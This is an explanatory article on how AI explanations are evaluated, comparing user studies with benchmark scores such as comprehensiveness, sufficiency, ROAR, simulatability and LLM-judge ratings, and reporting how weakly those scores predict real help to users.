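# Testing AI explanations with real users and on benchmarks

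## What does it mean for an AI explanation to be good?

An AI explanation is anything a system shows with its output to tell the user why the model gave that output, or whether to believe it. The output itself, whether an answer, a prediction or a recommendation, is the advice. When a streaming service recommends a film, the recommendation is the advice, and the line underneath about what the subscriber watched last month is the explanation. Designers add explanations to help users catch the model's errors, to win users' trust, or because they think explanations are required by the European Union's data protection law, which has applied since 2018.

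Researchers test AI explanations in two main ways. In a benchmark, they grade explanations with a fixed dataset and a scoring rule, without anyone using the explanations for a task. In a field test, they give explanations to the intended users, who then do their own tasks. The results sometimes differ, partly because "good" has several meanings and each kind of test measures only some of them.

### Common forms

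Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *What can AI do for me?*, put three forms of explanation into one interface for Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question word by word and decide how early to risk an answer. A computer teammate offers guesses. On a question about a river, its best guess was the Congo River, with a confidence score of 0.1987, ahead of the Zambezi at 0.1121. These scores are not probabilities, so 0.1987 means little alone, but a large gap between the top two guesses usually marks a confident prediction. The player also saw retrieved evidence below the question, in this case a snippet about a river navigable downstream from Kisangani. The interface could also highlight words that the question shares with the evidence, so the player could check whether the computer had used the right clues.

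Chatbots have made free-text reasons the most familiar form of explanation. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to prepare right and wrong answers with supporting paragraphs. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The supporting paragraph gave the population of Brazil as about 213 million and that of the continent as about 430 million, so a reader could catch the mistake by dividing the two numbers.

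Recommendation services favour a shorter form, the "because you read" line. In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017) showed readers of Blendle, a Dutch news service, reasons such as "Because you often read about" a given topic. They produced these lines with rules of thumb, to justify the choice of article rather than to describe the ranking algorithm. The ChatGPT paragraphs are similar. Kim and colleagues note that such text supports the answer without necessarily reflecting how the model reached it.

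### Faithful, plausible, useful

Whether an explanation is good depends on what one wants from it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often treated as one. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. A text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but nothing in that training makes them faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of the model's reasoning.

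A third property is usefulness, which is whether people do their task better with the explanation than without it. Usefulness doesn't necessarily follow from the other two properties. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that displays a heat map over the input text, with the supposedly important words coloured in. The map colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the maps that colour content words more convincing, so they trust the model more often when it is right, and their results improve even though every map is false as an account of what the model did.

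A rise in users' performance shows that the explanations look better when the model is right than when it is wrong, but it cannot show that they are true. Accurate explanations don't always help users, either. A full printout of a neural network's weights would be accurate but useless to a trivia player with eight seconds to answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of faithfulness tests altogether. They argue that anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. This is a good argument for benchmarks, but faithfulness is still hard to score. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use stand-in measures that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary with the task and the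 model.

### Seven aims, some of them at odds

Research on recommender systems, the software that picks films, products or articles for people, distinguishes more kinds of usefulness. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff, 2012) lists seven aims that an explanation can serve, and Tintarev still presented the same seven in an inaugural lecture in 2023. *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) turns each aim into a statement for users to rate, which makes the differences easier to see.

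| Aim | What the explanation should do | What users rate, in the survey by Balog and Radlinski (paraphrased) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Explain how the system works | It shows me what the recommendation rests on |
| Scrutability | Let users tell the system it is wrong | It lets me say how well the system understood my tastes |
| Trust | Raise users' confidence in the system | It helps me trust the recommendation |
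| Effectiveness | Help users make good decisions | It helps me work out how much I will like the film |
| Persuasiveness | Convince users to try or buy | It makes me want to watch the film |
| Efficiency | Help users decide faster | It speeds up my decision |
| Satisfaction | Make the system easier or more pleasant to use | It makes choosing easier |

Faithfulness is mainly part of transparency, and an explanation can be effective without being faithful. Tintarev and Masthoff give the example "It is a funny comedy", which may help someone choose a film even if the system picked it because people with similar tastes had liked it.

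An explanation that persuades someone to choose a poorly suited item is not effective, because it leads to a worse choice. In *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023) asked 129 people to choose repeatedly among three films they had not seen. A recommender had used each person's earlier ratings to estimate which film would suit them best and which least. Each film came with four short remarks drawn from real reviews, normally two favourable and two unfavourable. When the researchers changed only the selection of remarks, showing more praise for the least suitable film, its share of choices rose from 32% to 38%. This is weak evidence on its own, since the margins of error were 7 and 9 points. The same change raised the middle film's share from 28% to 42%.

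Satisfaction can also conflict with effectiveness, which is more awkward because the easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people whether they like it. Tintarev and Masthoff had 47 university staff and students rate digital cameras from a short explanation, then read customer reviews as a substitute for owning the camera, then rate it again. A small gap between the two ratings meant that the explanation had given an accurate impression. Some participants saw the three features they had marked as most important, while others all saw price, brand and camera type. People liked the personalised version more (3.27 against 2.38 on a seven-point scale), but their first ratings were less accurate with it, with an average gap of 1.88 points against 1.14. Personalisation did help people form an opinion, since far fewer declined to give a first rating with it (1.6% against 16.7%). The comparison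 excludes those cases, which may make the standard version look more accurate than it was.

A questionnaire can easily miss such conflicts. When Balog and Radlinski had people rate explanations on all seven aims, the ratings correlated strongly with each other, and satisfaction correlated with many of the other aims. Someone who likes an explanation tends to rate it highly on every aim.

### Three levels of evaluation

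*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanations by who takes part and what they do.

The cheapest level, which Doshi-Velez and Kim call functionally-grounded, involves no people. Researchers choose a formal property to stand in for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions, and compute it. Benchmarks belong here, including those graded by a large language model. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this level is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the property, but they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

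Human-grounded tests use real people on simplified tasks. Participants might pick the better of two explanations, or look at an input and its explanation and guess what the model will output. Guessing the output is a proxy task, which stands in for the task people would do outside the study. Most laboratory studies are human-grounded. They can recruit members of the public, who are cheaper and easier to find than doctors or fraud analysts, and they suit general questions, such as which explanations people can absorb under time pressure.

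At the application-grounded level, real users do real tasks. For example, doctors diagnose patients, or students do homework with hints and then take a test. Field tests belong to this level and are either realistic or live. A realistic test has real users and a real task but uses an interface built for the study, as when Feng and Boyd-Graber had trivia enthusiasts play Quizbowl. A live test runs inside a product people already use. It is usually an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions and compares what they do, as ter Hoeve and colleagues did with Blendle's readers.

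The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. For example, studies that ask ordinary people to judge the price of a used car, when no one is buying a car, fall between the upper two. Small departures from real conditions can also change the result. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) describes a rerun of an earlier study of online fraud detection with fewer simplifications. The rerun found no evidence that the explanations were useful, a drastically different conclusion from the original study's.

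Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that the levels of evaluation have to inform one another, and that a score computed without people is worth having if it tracks performance in real settings. Testing whether it does requires a common measure of how much an explanation helped.

### The explanation effect

The explanation effect is the result people get with an AI's advice and explanation, minus the result they get with the advice alone. Comparing explained advice with no AI at all would mix the effect of the explanation with the effect of the advice.

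An explanation's effect on yes/no decisions has two parts, because the AI's advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI predictions; rejecting correct ones is under-reliance. Suppose an explanation makes the advice more convincing in general, so that users follow right advice 90% of the time instead of 75%, and wrong advice 60% of the time instead of 30%. Whether users then make more correct decisions overall depends on how often the model is right.

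| Correct decisions out of 100 | Model right on 80 | Model right on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone: right advice followed | 60 | 45 |
| Advice alone: wrong advice overridden | 14 | 28 |
| **Advice alone: total** | **74** | **73** |
| With explanation: right advice followed | 72 | 54 |
| With explanation: wrong advice overridden | 8 | 16 |
| **With explanation: total** | **80** | **70** |
| **Explanation effect** | **+6** | **−3** |

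The explanation and the users' behaviour are the same in both columns, but the explanation helps with one model and harms with the other. If *a* is the share of cases in which the model is right, the explanation's effect is *a* times the rise in following right advice, minus (1 − *a*) times the rise in following wrong advice. Here that is 0.15*a* − 0.30(1 − *a*), which is positive only when the model is right in more than two-thirds of cases. Below that accuracy, people would do better without the explanation.

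The favourable column is also somewhat suspect. Over-reliance doubled there, and a user would get the same final score of 80 by accepting all the advice without reading it. The sum also weights all errors equally, whereas a doctor or a fraud investigator would consider some more serious than others.

Real data show a milder version of the same pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. When people were given written explanations, they followed right advice more often (74.6% of the time, up from 69.9%). They overrode wrong advice slightly less often (37.7%, down from 40.0%), but that drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, but no group scored above 66.9%, and people would have scored 75% by agreeing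 with the AI every time.

Some explanations move the two rates in opposite directions. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered hard factual questions with an AI that was wrong half the time by design. Adding free-text reasons raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2% and with wrong ones from 78.2% to 82.8%. Adding links to sources instead, a form of retrieved evidence, raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and cut agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. If those rates held, the links would help whatever the model's accuracy, while the reasons would do harm if the model were wrong often enough. When the reasons contradicted themselves, as in the Brazil example, people agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 83.3% when the reasons were consistent.

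## How do benchmarks score an explanation without a user?

A benchmark has no users, so it can't measure the explanation effect, and researchers have to score something else. If the explanation is a set of highlighted words, they usually remove those words and look at how the model's output changes. If it is a set of written reasons, they may compare them with reasons a person wrote, or use a second language model to grade them.

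### Deleting the highlighted words

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive with a confidence of 0.90, and an explanation highlights five words as the reason. If the model relied on those words, its confidence should fall when they are gone and hold up when they are all that is left. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, an early benchmark for text models, turned these two expectations into scores that are still standard:

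- Comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence without the highlighted words
- Sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

Both scores use the model's confidence in its original prediction, here "positive". If that confidence drops from 0.90 to 0.35 without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. If it is 0.80 with only those words, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the words suffice.

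Many explanation methods give every word an importance score instead of picking out a few words. For these, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the drops in confidence. They also score random rankings for comparison. They tested LIME, which estimates each word's importance by querying the model on altered copies of the text. On film reviews, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for random ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses a coarser version that counts only changes in the predicted category. With two categories, a fall in confidence from 0.90 to 0.55 is not counted because the predicted category stays the same.

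Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Take the sentence "The plot is not bad and the acting is superb", which a model calls positive with a confidence of 0.90. One explanation highlights "superb" and the other highlights "not". With invented but plausible confidences, the scores might be:

| Highlighted word | Confidence without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Confidence on it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
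|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| not | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Deleting "not" reverses the meaning of half the sentence, but the word conveys little meaning on its own. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, infidelity, can rank two explanations in opposite orders. To compute infidelity, researchers randomly alter the input many times, use the importance scores to predict how much the model's output will change each time, and average the squared errors of these predictions.

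Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores can disagree in this way even when none is faulty. The scores test different claims: that the words were necessary for the model's output, that they were sufficient on their own, or that the importance scores predict how much the output changes when the words are altered. Someone has to decide which claim an explanation makes before choosing a score. Otherwise, a developer can report whichever score looks best.

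### Retraining after deletion

Deletion also leaves fragments such as "The plot is and the acting is", which are unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's confidence may fall because important words are missing, or just because the text is garbled.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large this effect can be with images. Their network classified 76.68% of photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant colour. They then trained new networks on photographs altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, so most of the first network's loss of accuracy came from the images looking unfamiliar.

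Their remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. Researchers replace the top-ranked share of pixels, train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The further accuracy falls, the better the ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, using a ranking that put the useless features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the worst possible ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

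The main drawback is computing time. For the study, the researchers trained five networks on each of 540 modified datasets. Several popular methods did no better than random rankings. Only two methods, both of which combine many noisy estimates, clearly did better.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the explanation describes the original network, not the new one. Hooker and colleagues reply that if accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample with two-pixel images, where the correct label is always the value of the first pixel. If some models rely on the first pixel and others on the second, a faithful map marks the first pixel only for the models that use it. A map that always marks the first pixel carries no information about the model,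 but it gets a better ROAR score because deleting that pixel leaves a new network nothing to learn from.

The same thing happens with real photographs. Song and colleagues blurred heat maps before running the ROAR test. Blurring uses only the map itself, so it can't add information about the model, but it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. It probably helps because the test then deletes solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than deleting scattered dots. On photographs of birds, retrained networks reached 71% accuracy after losing a random half of the pixels, but 28% after losing one random rectangle of the same area.

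Some recent work on text avoids retraining by deleting words only partially. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software suite for comparing explanation methods, blanks out random parts of each word's internal representation, using the importance scores to set how much of each word to keep. This takes much less computation than ROAR and leaves the input closer to ordinary text, though the altered input is still artificial.

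### Agreement with the words people mark

Another approach is to ask people which words justify the correct label, and compare the model's highlights with theirs. The usual formula is intersection over union, or IOU:

IOU = number of words marked by both ÷ number of words marked by either

Suppose an annotator marks six words and the explanation highlights four, three of which are the same. The IOU is the number of shared words divided by the number marked by either, which is 3/7, or about 0.43. DeYoung and colleagues count a match only above 0.5, so this explanation doesn't qualify. They also compute a less strict score from precision (three of the four highlighted words are right, or 0.75) and recall (three of the annotator's six words are found, or 0.50). The harmonic mean of the two, called F1, is 0.60.

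ERASER applies these scores to seven datasets, which range from pairs of short sentences to full reports of medical trials averaging 4,761 words and word pieces. On its yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, an individual annotator's F1 against the majority averaged only 0.62, so a model that scored much higher would agree with the majority more closely than a typical annotator did.

The more basic objection is that the model may have relied on different words from the ones annotators marked. Suppose a classifier has learned to look for a star rating at the end of each review. A faithful explanation would highlight the rating, but it would score badly because annotators marked phrases about the acting. An explanation that highlighted those phrases would score well even though the classifier didn't use them. DeYoung and colleagues themselves point out that agreement with annotators measures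 plausibility, not faithfulness.

In one real case, they compared LIME with rankings based on attention (the weights a network uses to combine information from different words) for the same film-review model. The attention rankings agreed better with the human marks (0.417 against 0.280, on a score that rewards ranking marked words first), but deleting LIME's top words lowered the model's confidence more (0.187 against 0.129).

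Agreement scores are still useful alongside a deletion test. If the highlights pass the deletion test but don't match the human marks, the model itself may be relying on the wrong clues. Agreement scores are harder to apply to free-text reasons because, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes, there is no correct explanation to compare them against.

### Predicting what the model will do

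Simulatability scores explanations using the proxy task of guessing a model's output, and it works for free text as well as highlights. The predictor may be a person or a second model, and the score is usually its accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. For example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) collects predictions from both people and language models before and after showing them the explanations. The subtraction matters because a competent model is often right, so anyone who knows the right answer can predict its output fairly well without an explanation.

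A language model is a much cheaper predictor than a person, and fluent prose doesn't necessarily improve its predictions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found that, among explanations based on highlights, a plain template quoting the most important sentence improved predictions the most. Having a language model rewrite the top evidence in more fluent prose produced only very small gains.

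However, an automated predictor can score well without using the explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that guesses a person's occupation from a biography. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would match it 50% of the time. Predictors given only the category names, with no examples or explanations, scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, presumably because the same texts mislead both models. Explanations added little to these scores.

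The content of the explanations also mattered less than one would hope. One method described the category "dentist" with terms such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another gave only academic terms that counted against it, such as "Professor" and "Faculty". Predictors had the same average score of 0.712 with both methods on the set of dentists, physicians and surgeons.

Hiding the category names behind labels such as "Class 1" is meant to make the predictor learn from the explanations, but it can also reward an explanation for simply revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested this with a dummy explanation that just names the hidden category, such as "surgeon". It contains nothing about how the classifier works, but it beat every real method they compared. They recommend including this dummy as a control, using several predictors, and choosing tasks that a language model can't easily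 solve by itself. Their predictors were fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning. Stronger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at solving the tasks without them.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) treats an explanation as a hypothesis about the model. An evaluator reads the explanation, predicts the model's behavior in unseen situations, and compares the predictions with what the model does. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, including "why" and "what if" questions. It scores informativeness as well as accuracy because a vague explanation is rarely wrong. In similar counterfactual tests of language models, researchers alter a question and check whether the model's answer changes as its explanation implied.

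### Scores for recommendation explanations

A recommendation has no correct answer the way a classification does, so researchers have had less to measure. *Can Offline Metrics Measure Explanation Goals?* (Zanon, Rocha and Manzato, 2023) reviewed 103 papers on explaining recommendations. In 61 of them, the evidence was either a few convincing examples or a count of words the explanations shared with user reviews. Only 14 reported experiments with people.

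BLEU and ROUGE, which researchers borrowed from machine translation and text summarisation, count the words or short sequences of words that two texts share. Here, the texts are a system's explanation of a product for a user and a review that the user wrote. BLEU divides the number of matches by the length of the explanation, and ROUGE divides it by the length of the review. Researchers who use these scores assume that people want explanations that resemble what they would have written themselves.

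Suppose the review is "the battery lasts all day". The explanation "the battery never lasts all day" means the opposite but contains all five words of the review, so on single words it scores 5/6 for BLEU and 5/5 for ROUGE. "It runs from morning to night on one charge" scores zero on both because it shares no words with the review, though it means much the same. Newer scores such as BERTScore use a language model to compare meanings, so they handle paraphrases better, but similar texts can still make different claims.

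In *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, Kabongo and Guigue (2025) used a language model to break Amazon reviews into single statements, such as that a sweater has a cute design or that its material feels cheap. They then checked how many statements in each generated explanation were supported by the user's review. Six systems had BERTScores between 0.81 and 0.90, but on average only 4% to 33% of their statements were supported. The systems also ranked differently on the two measures. XRec, the only system built on a large language model, was among the worst for similarity but had the highest share of supported statements in four of the five product categories.

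These percentages probably overstate the problem. A reviewer mentions only a few features, so an explanation can be true of the product and still lack support in that review. In addition, a small language model did the checking, and a second checking method ranked the systems differently.

The choice of reference text can distort a score too. In *The Oracle and The Prism* (2025), a large language model got the best ROUGE scores largely because the reference explanations were its own earlier outputs. The references shared its phrasing and its factual errors.

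Other scores are based on product features instead of whole phrases. *FIRE* (2025) lists several in common use. The feature matching ratio is the share of explanations that mention the intended feature, and the feature coverage ratio is the share of all known features that appear somewhere in the output. Another score counts unique sentences, to catch systems that give everyone the same sentence. Kabongo and Guigue note that feature matching ignores sentiment, so "the screen is dim" and "the screen is bright" both count as mentioning the screen.

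A separate set of scores applies to explanations drawn from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Zanon and colleagues give the example of a film service that recommends *Forrest Gump* to someone who has watched *Saving Private Ryan*. The explanation could link the films through their genre (drama), their star (Tom Hanks) or their costume designer (Joanna Johnston). Three scores grade such choices:

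- **Recency** is higher when the explanation refers to a film the user watched lately. It is a running average over the user's history in order of time, *sᵢ* = 0.7*sᵢ*₋₁ + 0.3*tᵢ*, where *tᵢ* is the time of the *i*th interaction, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- **Popularity** uses the same formula, but replaces time with the number of links that an attribute has in the graph. "Drama" scores far higher than a costume designer.
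- **Diversity** is the number of different attributes across a user's explanations, divided by the number of recommendations, or by the number of available attributes if that is smaller. Ten recommendations that use four attributes score 0.4.

The three scores are based on the assumption that people prefer explanations with recent, familiar and varied content. But familiarity and variety can conflict. For example, explaining all ten films with "drama" maximises popularity while giving a diversity of only 0.1. The scores are also calculated separately for each user, so a system could score well while giving every user the same few reasons. To detect this, Zanon and colleagues also count the different attributes shown across all users. None of these scores depends on how the recommender works, so they can't measure faithfulness.

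### Language models as judges

Instead of a formula, researchers can use a large language model as a judge (an "LLM judge"), which applies written criteria to grade an explanation or choose the better of two. It can assess things that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether a reason is relevant or misleading. *Rank, Don't Generate* (2026) notes that LLM judges can match human opinions better than earlier scores do, but that their grades and choices depend heavily on how the instructions are worded. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, describe a judge that Netflix tuned on its own staff's ratings, partly because such models have known biases.

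Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour the answer shown first, or the one shown second. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on general chatbot answers by showing each pair in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first position half the time. The judges' rates differed from one half by between 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B), so the most biased judge chose its favoured position about 69% of the time. Swapping the order exposes this bias, but repeating the test in the same order doesn't, because a judge that always picks the first answer is consistent.

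Evidence on verbosity bias, a preference for longer answers, is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost none, with a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for every judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured more directly whether the longer answer won, and found that most judges favoured longer answers. Some did so regardless of content, while Claude and GPT-4o penalised padding. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges able to read images were even more vulnerable to verbosity than to position. We can't yet conclude that newer models are free of this bias.

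Judges may also favour their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* reports that models tended to give higher grades to their own outputs. This result is hard to interpret because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model's own text may really be better.

Developers often defend a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

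κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. On one widely used test, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. All 21 judges showed a gap between the two measures. Part of the gap probably comes from ties, which the agreement figure leaves out, rather than from chance agreement. A judge's rank on one test was also a poor guide to its rank on another. For example, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on one test and twentieth on the next.

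Like a human rater, a judge that sees only the advice and the explanation can check whether the reason is clear, relevant and true of the world, but not whether it is faithful.

### Benchmark suites in 2025 and 2026

ERASER and ROAR are now mostly of historical interest as suites, but newer suites use their scores and some of their data. *Explainability in Practice* (2025) lists M4, LATEC, BEExAI and EvalxNLP as unified benchmarks for explanations that highlight words. M4 compares methods across text and images. EvalxNLP covers only text and combines soft deletion, agreement with human marks and measures of compactness. It includes film reviews, sentence pairs and HateXplain, a set of 20,000 social media posts in which annotators marked the words that justified labels such as "hate speech".

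Benchmarks for written explanations are newer and less settled. Poché and colleagues introduced ConSim in 2025 and then criticised it in the study above. It scores descriptions of the concepts a model has learned by how well they help another model predict the first model's outputs. Kabongo and Guigue released their Amazon statements as a benchmark for recommendations. JudgeBench and RewardBench, which are often discussed alongside these benchmarks, test LLM judges on general tasks and do not grade explanations.

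No method scores best on every measure, even within one suite. The table shows four of the eight methods that Dhaini and colleagues ran on the same film-review model.

| Method | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion curve (lower is better) | F1 with human marks (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | **0.251** | **0.001** | 0.956 | 0.295 |
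| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | **0.882** | 0.295 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.920 | 0.294 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.947 | **0.316** |

Bold figures are the best among the eight methods. Saliency, which measures how much the output changes when each word is altered very slightly, came first on both soft deletion scores but last on the deletion curve, which tracks how fast the model's performance falls as the words ranked highest by the method are removed. All three scores are meant to measure faithfulness. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the words, agreed best with the human marks but ranked seventh on soft sufficiency.

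## Do higher benchmark scores mean more help for people?

Choosing between methods such as saliency and SHAP would be easier if researchers knew which benchmark scores are higher for explanations that help people. Testing this requires scoring a set of explanations, giving the same explanations to people, and comparing the results. Only a few studies have done this. Most found a weak relationship or none between scores and help, though many compared so few kinds of explanation that they could have missed a real relationship.

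### Heat maps on photographs

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and one group saw nothing else. A second group also saw a heat map from GradCAM, and a third saw one from Extremal Perturbation. Both methods mark the pixels most important to the label. A fourth group saw a map from a separate program, which marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. The last group saw three similar training photographs with the same label.

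The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs, including some that the researchers had altered to fool it.

| Shown besides the label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet (1,000 varied categories) | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
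| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

GradCAM's explanation effect was close to zero on both sets. The map that ignores the classifier did about as well, which suggests that faithfulness mattered little to how people performed on this task. Showing people similar photographs worked better than GradCAM on ImageNet but hurt their performance on dog breeds, probably because the wrong breed can look almost identical to the right one.

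Heat maps looked better when the researchers dropped the altered photographs and reweighted the rest to match ImageNet's usual mix, in which the classifier is right far more often. Accuracy was then 84.8% with confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a heat map. People who saw explanations tended to accept the classifier's label more often, which helps when the label is usually right.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better on the photographs whose heat maps had higher scores. They used three common scores, which all compare the map with a box a person drew around the object. Two are based on intersection over union, and the third checks whether the map's hottest point falls inside the box. For GradCAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In the other cases they were between −0.12 and 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 means the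 score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

This result is limited in three ways. The three scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The comparison also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it tested whether a high-scoring map helps people accept a right label, not whether it helps them catch a wrong one. Finally, only about two people judged each photograph with a given type of map, so much of the variation in accuracy is luck, which pushes any correlation towards zero.

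*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested a faithfulness score instead, using a version of the deletion curve. The researchers recruited 1,150 people online, of whom about 720 passed their checks. Participants studied five photographs along with the classifier's outputs and, in most groups, heat maps. They then guessed the classifier's outputs for seven new photographs, and repeated the cycle twice. The new photographs came without heat maps, so participants could not read the answers off a map. The researchers measured a method's usefulness as people's accuracy after training with its maps, divided by accuracy after training without maps. A value above 1 means the maps helped.

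There were three tasks, and the usefulness of the same method varied a lot between them:

| Training maps | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
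| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. After one round of training, people with GradCAM maps correctly predicted its outputs 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. No method helped people with the fox images. Figures in bold are significantly better than the results of training without maps.

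Deletion scores did not predict any of these results. For the huskies and the leaves, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful by this measure. Low faithfulness didn't explain the failure on foxes either. The visual similarity of the highlighted parts in the two categories was a better predictor. A heat map can show that a classifier uses a fox's ears, but not whether it uses their shape, size or colour. If both kinds of fox have similar ears, the viewer learns little, however faithful the map is.

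In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), Biessmann and Refiano also compared scores computed without people against experiments with people. The scores ranked the explanation methods inconsistently and did not reflect how useful the explanations were to people. Their 2021 follow-up is titled *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans Are Not Correlated*.

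### Recommendation scores and what users notice

The evidence is more favourable for recommendations, although the question is easier. Zanon and colleagues compared two algorithms, ExpLOD v2 and PEM, which explain a film recommendation by naming something the film shares with others the user has liked. With the recommender they later used in their experiment, ExpLOD v2 scored higher for popularity (0.53 against 0.13), and PEM scored higher for diversity (0.94 against 0.63).

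The researchers then had 55 people each pick ten films they liked. Participants received five recommendations, with explanations from both algorithms side by side, and said which set of explanations was more diverse, familiar or convincing, among other qualities. Twenty-five people found PEM's explanations more diverse, and 24 found ExpLOD v2's more familiar. In both cases, more people agreed with the offline score than disagreed, but those who agreed were fewer than half of the participants.

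A higher score did not mean a better explanation in every respect. People found PEM's varied explanations more convincing and learned more about the films from them. But they trusted the system more with ExpLOD v2 and better understood why it had recommended the films. For 19 participants, ExpLOD v2 happened to produce varied explanations too, and among them it beat PEM on persuasiveness as well as on trust and transparency. This suggests that variety makes explanations persuasive and familiarity makes them trustworthy, though 19 people are too few to be sure.

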